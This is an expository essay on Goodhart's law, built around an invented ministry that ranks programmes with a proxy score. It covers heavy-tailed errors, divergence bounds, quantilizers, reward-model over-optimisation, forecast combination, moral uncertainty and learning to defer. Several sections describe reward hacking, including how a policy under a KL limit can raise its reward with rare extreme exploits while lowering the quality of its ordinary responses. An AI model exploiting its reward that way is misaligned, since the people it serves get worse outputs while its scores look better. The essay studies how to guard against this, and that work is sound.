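In the normal case, the average target value keeps rising with the score at the same slope, even among the highest-scoring options, but the correlation among those options shrinks. If the overall correlation is 0.8, it is only about 0.33 among options scoring above 3, and it keeps falling as the threshold rises. This happens because options above a high threshold have nearly equal scores, so differences in score explain little of the variation in the target. A ministry that re-checked its score only on its highest-scoring programmes could therefore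 find a weak correlation and wrongly conclude that the score had stopped working.

Earlier work assumed that the error was independent of the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption and find that, with normal distributions, dependence changes the slope but doesn't make it negative as long as the target varies more than the error. If the error varies more and has a strong negative correlation with the target, the slope can be negative. But the correlation in the checked region would then also be negative, so nobody would have adopted the proxy.

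The result is different if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In an invented population of options, the target has a standard deviation of 1 and the ordinary error has one of 0.75, which makes the correlation between score and target 0.8. One option in a thousand also has 10 points added to its score by a questionnaire misprint unrelated to its value. An official who picks at random among options scoring above 2.5 gets an average target value of 1.8. If the official raises the cutoff to 5, the average drops to 0.1, because about 97% of the options above it have the misprint. A check on forty options would include no misprints about 96% of the time.

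A truly heavy-tailed error is like having such misprints in every size, so error always dominates once the bar is high enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for an error that is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the bar rises, the average target value falls back to what it would have been without selection. The paper also notes that a bounded reward avoids this result. In the misprint example, an official who counted every score above 2.5 as 2.5 and broke ties at random would be back at 1.8. This gives some support for capping the gains the ministry counts, though the right cap depends on how common misprints are.

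Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which large errors tend to come with low target values. The target averages 1 across all options. If the chance of an error above $t$ falls off like $1/t^2$, the average target among options scoring above 100 is about one ten-thousandth. If it falls off like $1/t^3$, a lighter tail, the average is about one millionth. The lighter tail, which would usually be safer, gives a worse result here because a huge error is so unlikely that it occurs almost only when the target is tiny. The relationship between errors and target values can therefore matter as much as the size of the errors.

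The evidence on real reward models is mildly encouraging. When Kwa and colleagues used one to score 16,000 responses from a chat model, the rewards looked roughly normal, though the results for 30,000 strings of random tokens were less clear. They also searched directly for strings with extreme rewards. The strings they found were so improbable, and their rewards so modest, that a model producing the best string 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and this kind of search can miss higher-reward strings.

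### Limiting how far choices move

One can do without any assumption about tails by limiting how far choices depart from the reference distribution. Let $f$ be that distribution and $g$ the distribution of cases that results from choosing with the proxy's help. Write $L = g/f$ for how many times more often a case now turns up. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared departure of this ratio from 1:

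$$D = E_f\left[(L - 1)^2\right].$$

Standardise the proxy and the target on $f$ as before, with correlation $r$. Because $P$ averages zero under $f$, the rise in the proxy is

$$m = E_g[P] = E_f\left[(L - 1)P\right].$$

Now split the target into a part that follows the proxy and a part that doesn't, $V = rP + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,U$, where $U$ has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with $P$ under $f$. This is always possible and doesn't require anything to be normal. It gives

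$$E_g[V] = r\,m + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\;E_f\left[(L-1)U\right].$$

Only the last expectation is unknown. To limit it, split $L - 1$ in the same way, into $mP + W$ with $W$ uncorrelated with $P$. The mean square of $L - 1$ is $D$ and that of $mP$ is $m^2$, which leaves $D - m^2$ for $W$. Since $U$ is uncorrelated with $P$, only $W$ contributes to the expectation, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality keeps it from falling below $-\sqrt{D - m^2}$. So

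$$E_g[V] \;\ge\; r\,m - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{D - m^2}.$$

Raising the proxy by $m$ uses up at least $m^2$ of divergence. Any divergence beyond that does nothing for the proxy, and the bound allows for all of it to be harmful. The right-hand side is positive only if

$$D < \frac{m^2}{1 - r^2}.$$

For a rise of one standard deviation, the limit on $D$ is 2.78 when the correlation is 0.8 and 1.33 when it is 0.5.

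*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) proves the same inequality by searching for the worst target that fits the known correlation. It builds on *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), which defined a proxy by its correlation with the target under a baseline behavior and showed that a chi-squared penalty protects the target. On the standard scale, the earlier paper's objective is $m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{D}$, which turns positive at the same $D$. The two versions therefore agree on which choices are sure to beat the baseline, though they may rank those choices differently.

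The guarantee runs out sooner than one might expect. Suppose that an official picks at random from the top-scoring fraction $q$ of a normal reference distribution. Then $D = 1/q - 1$, and with a correlation of 0.8 the figures are:

| Options picked from | Rise in proxy, $m$ | $D$ | Expected target if the normal model holds | Guaranteed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
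| Top fifth | 1.40 | 4 | 1.12 | 0.26 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 9 | 1.40 | −0.06 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | 99 | 2.13 | −3.62 |

Even choosing from the top tenth has no guarantee of beating a random pick. With a correlation of 0.5, the top half has none either. These bounds are tight, because for each row one can construct a target that has the stated correlation and meets the bound exactly. Such a target may be very odd, for instance one that dips only where the official is choosing. Liu and colleagues exclude some of the oddest by assuming that the target is a weighted sum of known features. The ministry could do the same with contentment, health and activity, but the bound would then depend on having listed the right features.

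The guarantee also depends on $r$, which has to be estimated. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing proxy and target on a sample and using the lower end of the confidence interval. If the ministry measured a correlation of 0.8 on forty programmes, the 95% interval would run from about 0.65 to 0.89, and the cautious limit on $D$ for a one-point rise would drop from 2.78 to 1.73. But the ministry can only measure how well the score correlates with interviews. If that correlation is 0.8, and the interviews correlate 0.8 with how well people's lives are going, the correlation between the score and how well people's lives are going could be as low as 0.28. The limit would then be 1.09, just above 1, the smallest $D$ that allows a one-point rise.

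A wrong value of $r$ can sharply reduce the true reward. Liu and colleagues trained agents on a simulated tomato-watering task, each with a different assumed correlation. Agents trained with values from 0.2 to 0.6 earned true rewards between 6.65 and 8.24, while the others earned about 1 or less. Liu and colleagues chose $r$ by comparing worst-case results and acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it.

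### Cases the reference distribution never produces

Written out as a sum over cases, the chi-squared divergence is

$$D = \sum_x \frac{(g(x) - f(x))^2}{f(x)}.$$

Suppose the new choices produce some case 1% of the time. If the reference distribution produced it once in a million, that case alone adds about 100 to $D$. At once in a billion, it adds about 100,000. If the reference distribution never produced it, $D$ is infinite and the lower bound is minus infinity, as with the pair of curves. Both Laidlaw and colleagues and Liu and colleagues point out that a correlation measured under $f$ places no constraint on the target where $f$ is zero. Liu and colleagues' theorem explicitly excludes choices that lead to such cases.

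None of the ministry's forty programmes was a contentment drug. If the reference distribution is over kinds of programme, any chance of approving the drug makes $D$ infinite, whatever the dose. An analyst could get a modest divergence for the weak dose by describing programmes only by how much they raise the score, but using the bound would then mean assuming that 0.4 points from a drug are worth as much, on average, as 0.4 points from any other programme.

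In most applications, people also have to estimate $L$ from samples, usually by training a classifier to tell new cases from reference cases. Liu and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate shrinks at least as fast as the fourth root of the sample size grows, so halving this bound on the error takes sixteen times the data. In two of their simulated tasks, the classifier found no unfamiliar cases, and they could not tell whether there were none or it had missed them.

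### KL limits

Developers of language models mostly use a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

$$K = \sum_x g(x)\,\log\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}.$$

Developers who train a model against a reward model usually subtract a multiple of $K$ from the reward, where $f$ is the distribution of responses before this training. They hope this keeps the new model's responses in the region where the reward model is accurate.

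A KL limit gives some protection if the target is well behaved. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a standard inequality to show that when the target is normal under the reference distribution, a divergence of $K$ can't raise its average by more than $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. By symmetry, it can't lower the average by more than that. So with $K = 0.5$, the average can fall by at most one standard deviation, however bad the proxy is. The bound limits the damage but doesn't guarantee any improvement.

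Guaranteeing improvement requires an assumption about the proxy's error. Kwa and colleagues show that if error and target are independent and both light-tailed, and the target has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the target without limit. They add that independence seems to fail in practice. They also prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some choices reach arbitrarily high proxy scores at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, without improving the target.

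The trick is to produce enormous scores very rarely. Say that the reference chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and that a model learns to produce such scores with probability $10/t$, which adds at least 10 to its average score:

| Threshold $t$ | Reference probability | New probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one in $10^9$ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | about $10^5$ |
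| 100,000 | one in $10^{15}$ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | about $10^7$ |

The second model behaves normally 99.99% of the time. Its KL divergence is tiny because KL depends on the logarithm of the ratio $g/f$, while chi-squared depends on the ratio itself and rises a hundredfold. A limit on chi-squared always implies a limit on KL, since $K \le \log(1 + D)$, but the table shows that the converse is false.

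These bad choices exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues say the reward and the divergence will more likely grow together under the usual penalty, which may let the target rise too. They are more worried about training that holds $K$ at a fixed value. A model that can't diverge any further can still raise its average reward by making its exploits more extreme, and it can offset the added divergence by lowering the quality of its ordinary responses.

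Laidlaw and colleagues raise a separate problem with the usual penalty, which compares the actions two models would take in the same situation. In a task with many steps, small differences in action can add up, as when a slight change in steering takes a car off the road. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer to compare how often each situation and action comes up over the whole task. But heavy-tailed error can make a KL limit fail with this comparison too, as Kwa and colleagues note, so it isn't a substitute for changing the divergence.

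### Drawing from the top fraction

A quantilizer limits harm without using a correlation at all. Laidlaw and colleagues list it among the alternatives to penalties and credit it to Taylor (2016). It takes a trusted distribution of options, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ by probability. No option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so for any harm $h$ that is never negative,

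$$E_g[h] = \frac{1}{q}\,E_f\left[h \cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{top } q}\right] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_f[h],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}_{\text{top } q}$ is 1 for options in the top fraction and 0 for the rest. If a random ordinary programme does 0.02 units of expected harm, a programme drawn from the top tenth does at most 0.2, even if the harmful programmes are exactly the ones that score best. An official who always takes the single highest score has no such limit. In the misprint population, drawing from roughly the top 2.4% gives an average target value of 1.8, and that pool still contains a few misprints.

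The inequality bounds harm but doesn't guarantee any benefit. The table for the chi-squared bound showed that drawing from the top tenth need not beat drawing at random. The bound on harm is also only as good as the trusted distribution. If one ordinary programme in ten thousand is a disaster, as many as one in a thousand could be a disaster in the top tenth, and a ministry that draws from it every week will eventually pick one. A quantilizer built on the forty programmes would never approve the contentment drug, even if the drug were good, because the drug isn't among the options.

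### How much divergence the data can support

None of these limits depends directly on how many cases people checked. Aouad and colleagues, writing in September 2026, connect the two for reward models trained on pairwise comparisons, in which someone says which of two responses is better. They imagine a large stock of possible responses whose true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of them is relevant to any given request. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the average gain over the original model is at most

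$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The KL half of this is the limit on how far a normal target can rise. The other half comes from the number of comparisons. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a request. Nothing in the data distinguishes the remaining responses from average, so a model can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows only like the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons that achieves a gain of the same order.

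The KL budget should therefore grow like $\log(pM)$, so each doubling of the data supports only about 0.7 more units of divergence. If one response in a hundred is relevant, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling only from about 2.3 standard deviations to 4.2.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. Its ratings were the gold score, the stronger evaluation that replaces the target in an experiment. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. These models then picked the response they rated highest from up to 8,192 responses to each new request. In the main series, growth with $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score reached with each amount of data, compared with 80% for growth with $\sqrt{M}$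 and 57% for growth in proportion to $M$.

But plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and with the smallest model and noisy comparisons it fitted slightly better than the predicted form. Across all ten settings, the predicted form explained between 94.7% and 99.2%, a wider range than the 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract. So the experiment is good evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, and weaker evidence for the exact formula. It also doesn't quite test the theory's mechanism. In the theory, a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, but the trained models did well on new requests and responses, which required generalising.

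Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget growing faster than $\log(pM)$ risks over-optimisation, in which pushing the proxy higher stops helping the target or starts to hurt it. Their upper bound implies only that the extra divergence stops helping. To show that the bound is nearly achievable, they construct a case where the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, and in that case optimising it harder never lowers the expected target. Real reward models are not ideal estimates, and the evidence that gold scores fall comes from measured curves.

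## Rules for deferring, hedging and abstaining

Limiting optimisation is a kind of hedge, whether through a cap, a quantilizer or an algorithm such as HedgeTune, which tunes how strongly developers select a language model's outputs for reward. But these limits use only the proxy and its reference distribution, so they leave out the public's distaste for the contentment drug. A ministry that wants to use both the proxy and the public's distaste needs a rule for combining them, and another for when to act on neither.

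### Weighting two sources by their errors

Take an invented programme. Going by the satisfaction score, an analyst estimates that it will do 10 units of good over its lifetime. The public's intuition puts it at −4, and refusing it is worth 0. Suppose for now that both are estimates of the same quantity, that their errors are normal and independent, and that the ministry knows nothing else about the programme. If the typical errors (standard deviations) are $\sigma_P$ for the proxy and $\sigma_I$ for intuition, the most accurate weighted average gives the proxy a weight of

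$$w = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_I^2}$$

and gives intuition the rest. Let intuition's error be 10. Inside the checked region the proxy's error is 5, so it gets a weight of 0.8 and the combined estimate is +7.2. If the proxy's error grows to 15 outside the region, its weight drops to 0.31 and the estimate to +0.3. Following the proxy alone is the limiting case in which its error is tiny compared with intuition's, and following intuition alone is the reverse.

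The ministry should approve the programme at +7.2 and also, just barely, at +0.3. But the chance that it does harm is 5% with the smaller proxy error and 49% with the larger. One can put a price on that difference by asking what it would be worth to learn the true value $V$ before deciding:

$$E[\max(V, 0)] - \max(E[V], 0).$$

Learning the true value before deciding would improve the expected outcome by about 0.1 units for a rent subsidy, which is inside the checked region, and by about 3.2 units for a drug, which is outside it. Knowing the truth helps only if it would change the decision. That is unlikely for the subsidy, where the estimate is +7.2 with an error of 4.5, and nearly as likely as not for the drug, where the estimate is +0.3 with an error of 8.3. So the ministry should spend almost nothing on further checks of the subsidy and quite a lot on checks of the drug.

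The score and the public learned what a good life looks like from similar lives, so their errors probably correlate. The economists John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights for this case in 1969, for combining two forecasts. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors, the proxy's weight becomes

$$w = \frac{\sigma_I^2 - \rho\,\sigma_P\sigma_I}{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_I^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_P\sigma_I}.$$

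| Correlation of errors | Proxy's weight, proxy error 5 | Combined estimate | Proxy's weight, proxy error 15 | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | +7.2 | 0.31 | +0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | +10.0 | 0.14 | −2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | +14.7 | −0.24 | −7.3 |

The less accurate source gets zero weight when the correlation $\rho$ equals the ratio of the smaller error to the larger. At higher correlations, the assumptions give it a negative weight. When a shared mistake lowers both estimates, it lowers the less accurate one more, so the true value is probably higher than both. Few officials would act on an estimate of +14.7 that neither source supports, and they would be right to be wary, because it depends heavily on the exact value of $\rho$. Outside the region, any correlation above 0.11 is enough to change the decision from approval to refusal.

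### The error nobody has measured

All of this requires a figure for the proxy's error outside the checked region, but the checks measure the error only inside it, so the 15 was invented. I think this is the most serious objection to reliability weighting, and there are three partial replies.

The ministry may not need to know the proxy's exact error. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate stays positive as long as the proxy's error is below 15.8, so the ministry only needs to judge whether the error has roughly tripled. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the break-even point falls to 12.5. A break-even figure is easier to argue about than a point estimate, but the forty programmes are no better evidence of whether the error has tripled than of whether it is exactly 15.

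The disagreement is useful evidence of a large proxy error only when the two estimates are very far apart. If their errors are independent, the gap between them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_I^2}$. A gap of 14 points is then almost exactly as likely with a proxy error of 5 as with one of 15, while a gap of 40 would be about thirty times as likely with the larger error.

The last reply is to stop estimating weights and take a plain average, which here gives +3. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of forecasting research, finds that simple averages are hard to beat, and that methods which ignore correlations between errors tend to do better than those which estimate them. An equal-weight combination came third for yearly series in the M4 forecasting competition. One reason is that estimated weights are noisy. According to *On the Forecast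 Combination Puzzle* (2015), they can be further from the optimal weights than equal weights are, and even optimal weights would often improve on equal weights by so little that estimation error can cancel the gain. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still reports that Bates and Granger's weights perform poorly in practice.

The invented programme shows why. This is the typical error of the combined estimate under different weights, with independent errors:

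| Weight on the proxy | Error if the proxy's error is 5 | Error if the proxy's error is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.8 (best inside) | 4.5 | 12.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 9.0 |
| 0.31 (best outside) | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

An official who keeps the score's weight at 0.8 outside the checked region does worse than one who ignores the score. Equal weights are never the best choice in the table, but they are always close to it.

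Still, forecasters could discover that simple averages work because they eventually see what happened, whereas no one later observes the true value of a contentment drug. *Forecast combinations* also warns that averaging is unlikely to help when the forecasts rely on highly overlapping information. Averaging works best when the errors fall on opposite sides of the truth, and the ministry cannot tell whether the errors in +10 and −4 do.

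### Giving the programme to some people

Averaging estimates changes what the ministry believes, and it can still approve or refuse the drug outright. Splitting means giving the drug to only a fraction of the population. If total welfare is proportional to the number of people treated, splitting never maximises expected value. A programme worth +0.3 if everyone is treated is worth +0.15 if half are. Splitting makes sense if the ministry has a different goal, such as limiting regret, the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved.

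*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) studies a policy-maker who has trial results from other countries and must decide whether to adopt the policy at home. She assumes that the effect can't differ between two countries by more than a known constant times the distance between them, measured on characteristics such as income or age. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021), which supplies much of the mathematics, describes a closely related problem in which the people in the experiment and the people who would get the treatment come from different populations.

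Let $k$ be the largest possible difference between the nearest trial's true effect and the effect at home, and let $\sigma$ be the standard error of that trial's estimate $Y$. The rule with the smallest worst-case expected regret depends on how they compare:

- If $k$ is less than $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,\sigma$, or about $1.25\,\sigma$, she should go by the sign of the evidence and adopt fully or not at all.
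- If $k$ is larger, she should treat everyone when $Y$ is above some value $\rho^*$, treat nobody when it is below $-\rho^*$, and in between treat a share equal to $(Y + \rho^*)/(2\rho^*)$.

Suppose the ministry's estimate is +10 with a standard error of 5. If the move from ordinary programmes to the drug can change the effect by at most 5, the ministry should approve the drug for everyone. If the move can change the effect by as much as 15, $\rho^*$ is just under 15 and the ministry should give the drug to about 83% of people. Deciding by the estimate's sign alone could then lead to an expected regret of up to 8.7, while splitting limits it to 7.5.

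The rule compares possible bias with noise, so a more precise trial makes splitting more likely. This is because noise already provides some hedging. When the estimate is noisy, its sign varies from one sample to the next, so a policy-maker who follows the sign adopts the policy only some of the time when the true effect is near zero. A precise estimate removes that variation, so the policy-maker has to hedge deliberately by splitting.

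When $k$ is large, infinitely many rules minimise the worst-case regret, and they can disagree about the same data. At an estimate of 15, the rule above would treat everyone and another optimal rule would treat 92%. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) squares the regret before averaging it, which penalises large regrets more heavily, and finds that the best rule then always treats some people and not others, however narrow the uncertainty.

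Other standards are less helpful. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that a policy-maker who maximises welfare in the worst case should keep the status quo whatever the data. They also show that when the data leave the sign of the effect open over some range, no rule is dominated, meaning that no alternative does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. So the ministry can't rule out any policy without choosing a standard. If it chooses minimax regret, it must supply a $k$, which is the same sort of unsupported assumption as the earlier limit of two points of value per point of score.

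### Theories that are not measuring the same thing

Averaging +10 and −4 makes sense only if the score and the public are estimating the same quantity. If the dispute is about what makes a life go well, both numbers may be accurate but measure different things. Philosophers treat this as moral uncertainty (uncertainty about which moral view is right) and have proposed several ways to act under it.

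William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend maximising expected choiceworthiness where moral theories are comparable. Each theory assigns every option a number for how worthwhile it is. The decision-maker multiplies each number by their confidence in the theory, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. The two officials in the earlier example scored the drug +0.56 and −0.56, the first favouring contentment and the second activity. With 60% confidence in the rule that favours contentment, the drug's expected choiceworthiness is +0.11, so the ministry should approve it.

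But suppose the official who favours activity doubles all her numbers. She still ranks every option, and every gamble between options, exactly as before. The total is now −0.11, so the ministry should refuse. The calculation needs a common scale, which the officials' judgements don't provide.

A popular reply is to rescale each theory's numbers so that they have the same spread across the available options. Doubling a theory's numbers then has no effect, but adding an option can change the result. With 45% confidence in the rule that favours contentment, refusing the drug beats approving it when those are the only two options. If the ministry adds the rent subsidy, which the officials scored 0.26 and 0.24, approval ranks above refusal, though the subsidy ranks above both. This happens because the subsidy widens the spread of one official's scores and narrows the other's, so their views on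 the drug no longer count equally. One could rescale over every conceivable option instead, but nobody can list them all.

The method also lets a theory that assigns huge values outweigh all the others. If the ministry gives 1% confidence to a view on which the drug destroys something worth 1,000 units, the total falls to about −9.9, and the views that share the other 99% hardly affect it. Some people accept this, because a small chance of an enormous loss is often a good reason for caution. It is harder to accept when the stakes are enormous only because a theory's supporters chose large numbers, since supporters of a rival theory could choose large numbers in the opposite direction.

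Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a moral parliament as a way round the problem. Each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain and then vote. A theory held with 1% confidence gets 1% of the delegates, however large the values it assigns. To stop a bare majority from ignoring everyone else, the delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes. They might agree to offer the drug only to people in lasting misery who ask for it, because supporters gain most of what they care about and opponents lose little. The parliament is an appealing way to look for compromises, but it is incomplete as a formal rule because the result depends on how the delegates bargain and what happens if they fail to agree. It also gives little protection to a tiny minority that is right about the stakes.

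Reliability weighting can also limit the influence of a huge number when it comes from a measuring instrument rather than a moral theory. Suppose a proxy gives +1,000 with an error of about 1,000, and an intuition gives −4 with an error of 10. The combined estimate is −3.9, close to the intuition. If the analyst assumes that the proxy's error is still 10, the combined estimate is +498. An extreme score therefore does the most damage when the analyst assigns it the error that the proxy had on ordinary cases.

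### When to decline to decide

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) summarises C. K. Chow's classic rule that a classifier should abstain whenever its risk of error exceeds the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, the ministry should decide only when it is at least 90% sure of the sign. It is 95% sure inside the checked region and 51% sure outside, so it should approve the ordinary programme and abstain on the unfamiliar one.

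This version counts every mistake as equally bad. If mistakes are weighted by size instead, the expected loss from deciding now is 0.1 inside the region and 3.2 outside. Learning the truth is worth the same amounts, because it would let the ministry avoid that loss. Abstaining is best when someone can find out the answer for less than the expected loss.

Researchers usually judge an abstaining system by plotting its accuracy against its coverage, the share of cases it decides. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) reports such a curve for a model that sorted 10,000 hospital stays into care pathways:

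| Coverage | Accuracy on the cases decided |
|---|---|
| 100% | 34.8% |
| 23% | 64.3% |
| 8% | 86.4% |
| 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.9% | 98.6% |

Someone who needs 93% accuracy has to handle 97% of the patients another way. The curve rises steadily only if confidence tracks accuracy. Doku's exact condition is that, for any threshold, average accuracy in a band just below it is no higher than average accuracy above it.

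That condition can fail when the world changes. Doku trained a model on early film ratings, tested it on later ones, and had it abstain where it had the fewest past ratings. Dropping the 10% of predictions with the fewest past ratings cut the typical error slightly, from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035, which was worse than not abstaining. The number of past ratings measured how scarce the data were, but not how tastes had changed. When the model was tested on new users instead of later ratings, abstaining by rating count kept helping, and the error fell from 1.057 to 1.012. For the later ratings, it worked better to abstain where five copies of the model, trained from different random starts, disagreed most, which lowered the error to 1.001.

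The effects are small and come from a single-author preprint, but the pattern fits the example of the weak dose of the contentment drug. If a ministry based its confidence on how many past programmes had similar scores, it would be very confident about a rise of 0.4 points, because the forty checks covered that range well.

### A bonus for abstaining

Sawarni and colleagues connect abstention with distribution shift more directly. In their set-up, a policy assigns each person a treatment, no treatment or an abstention. Abstaining yields the average of the two outcomes, as a coin flip would, plus a bonus $p$. Their algorithm uses half the data to find the best policy and all those nearly as good, and lets each policy abstain on people for whom its assignment would differ from the best one's. It then uses the other half to pick the best abstaining policy. With a positive bonus, the upper bound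 on the shortfall from the best non-abstaining policy shrinks as $1/n$ for sample size $n$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for ordinary methods.

They then ask what happens if outcomes in use differ from outcomes in the data by up to $\alpha$ on average. In the worst case, a policy that commits to one treatment loses the full $\alpha$. A coin flip loses only half of that, because damage to either treatment reaches half the people. Write $V^{(p)}(\pi)$ for the value of a policy $\pi$ with bonus $p$, with coin flips counted as abstentions. The worst-case value is then

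$$\min V(\pi) = V^{(\alpha/2)}(\pi) - \alpha.$$

Guarding against a shift of size $\alpha$ is the same as adding a bonus of $\alpha/2$ to the value of abstaining, so the policy should commit only when one option's estimated advantage exceeds $\alpha$. If approving the drug has an estimated gain of +10, the ministry should approve it when the feared shift is 5. If the feared shift is 15, approving is worth −5 in the worst case and flipping a coin is worth −2.5.

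The equivalence assumes that the shift can lower the value of either option equally, but the ministry knows fairly well how people fare without the drug. If only the drug's effect can shift, refusing is worth 0 in the worst case, which is better than the coin flip, and the rule becomes to approve the drug if the estimated gain exceeds $\alpha$ and refuse it otherwise. The bonus also depends on a bound for the shift, so someone has to choose $\alpha$ just as they had to choose $k$.

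A more practical proposal in the same paper is to use the existing policy for every abstention and adopt the combined policy only if fresh data show an improvement with 95% confidence. Across more than 2,000 simulated runs, this kept the rate of false improvements at or below 5%. It found more real improvements than the other methods with samples of 1,000 or more, though a simpler method did better with 500 or fewer. But the fresh data must include the true outcome, because a ministry that tested the drug with its satisfaction score would very likely find an improvement.

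### Handing the case to someone else

A system that rejects a case under Chow's rule pays a fixed cost, whatever happens to the case afterwards. Learning to defer is a newer field in which the system also models the person who takes the case over. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the corresponding rule. If asking the expert costs $c$, the system should hand over a case $x$ when

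$$E[\text{system's loss} - \text{expert's loss} \mid x] \ge c.$$

Even where the score is unreliable, the ministry should defer to an expert panel only if the panel is more accurate. Suppose that on some unfamiliar class of programmes the score gets the direction right 60% of the time and the panel 55%. Deferring would then lead to more mistakes. On housing programmes, the score might be right 90% of the time and the panel 97%, so the ministry should ask the panel whenever doing so costs less than 7% of what a mistake costs. Field records are needed to tell whether people who overrule formulas do better on the cases they pick.

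The rule also assumes that the expert's accuracy stays constant. In a study of 197 radiologists that Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues make the rule depend on time, so that the system defers when the expert is more likely to be right at that moment. They tested this rule on sorting small images into ten classes, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators over a session. The rule raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points over a system that ignored time. Gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, though the smallest was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

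Most of the gain came from learning how a session usually goes, since withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern. But the system gets feedback only on the cases it defers, so a system that rarely defers can't detect when the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check.

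Deferring can also tire the expert. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model an expert whose accuracy depends on how many cases they have already handled that day. One simulated expert starts at 90% accuracy, rises to 100% and then declines towards 70%. Each referral can therefore lower accuracy on later and perhaps harder cases, which the simple rule doesn't take into account. Their system instead plans its referrals over a whole session, within a budget. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) adds experts who aren't always available, and in most of its tests sets the penalty for each consultation at a tenth of the penalty for a mistake.

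These methods use cases with known answers to learn when to defer. The ministry could use them to learn when to consult a panel about bus routes, but it has no known answers about contentment drugs, so it would have to extrapolate the panel's track record as well as the score's. If the drug became common, some panel members might also be taking it, and their judgments could change as a result, which would be a form of expert drift.

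### What waiting costs

Abstaining leaves the ministry's default in place, which has its own downsides. Chow's rule counts all of them in a single number, the cost of rejection. This number is easy to set too low because people rarely complain about benefits they never received.

Suppose the programme's benefits would be spread evenly over ten years and one year of waiting would reveal its true value. Inside the checked region, approving now is worth 7.2. Waiting is worth about 6.6, because the ministry gives up a tenth of the benefit to learn something that would rarely change its decision. Outside the region, approving now is worth 0.3 and waiting about 3.1. So the objection that abstaining forfeits benefits is decisive against waiting inside the checked region but fairly weak outside it.

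But if the ministry learns nothing during the year, waiting only delays the same decision. A ministry that says it needs more evidence should be able to name a result that would lead it to approve the drug and another that would lead it to refuse. If it can't, it is refusing the drug and should defend the refusal on its merits.

### When neither source is any use

Suppose the proxy and intuition each have an error of 100. The combined estimate is then +3 with an error of about 71, and reweighting the two won't make it reliable. Learning the truth would be worth about 27 units, far more than in the earlier cases, so it is best to look for a better source of evidence and keep options open in the meantime.

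If a decision can be reversed, trying something can be right even when the best estimate is that it does harm. With an error of 8.3, as before, and a combined estimate of −2, approving the programme permanently would be a mistake. But if running it for everyone for one year would reveal its true value, and the ministry could then withdraw it without lasting effects, the trial would be worth about +2. The ministry would expect to lose 0.2 during that year, but would get nine more years of benefit if the programme turned out to be good. If a trial on 1% of the population were equally informative, the expected loss would almost disappear.

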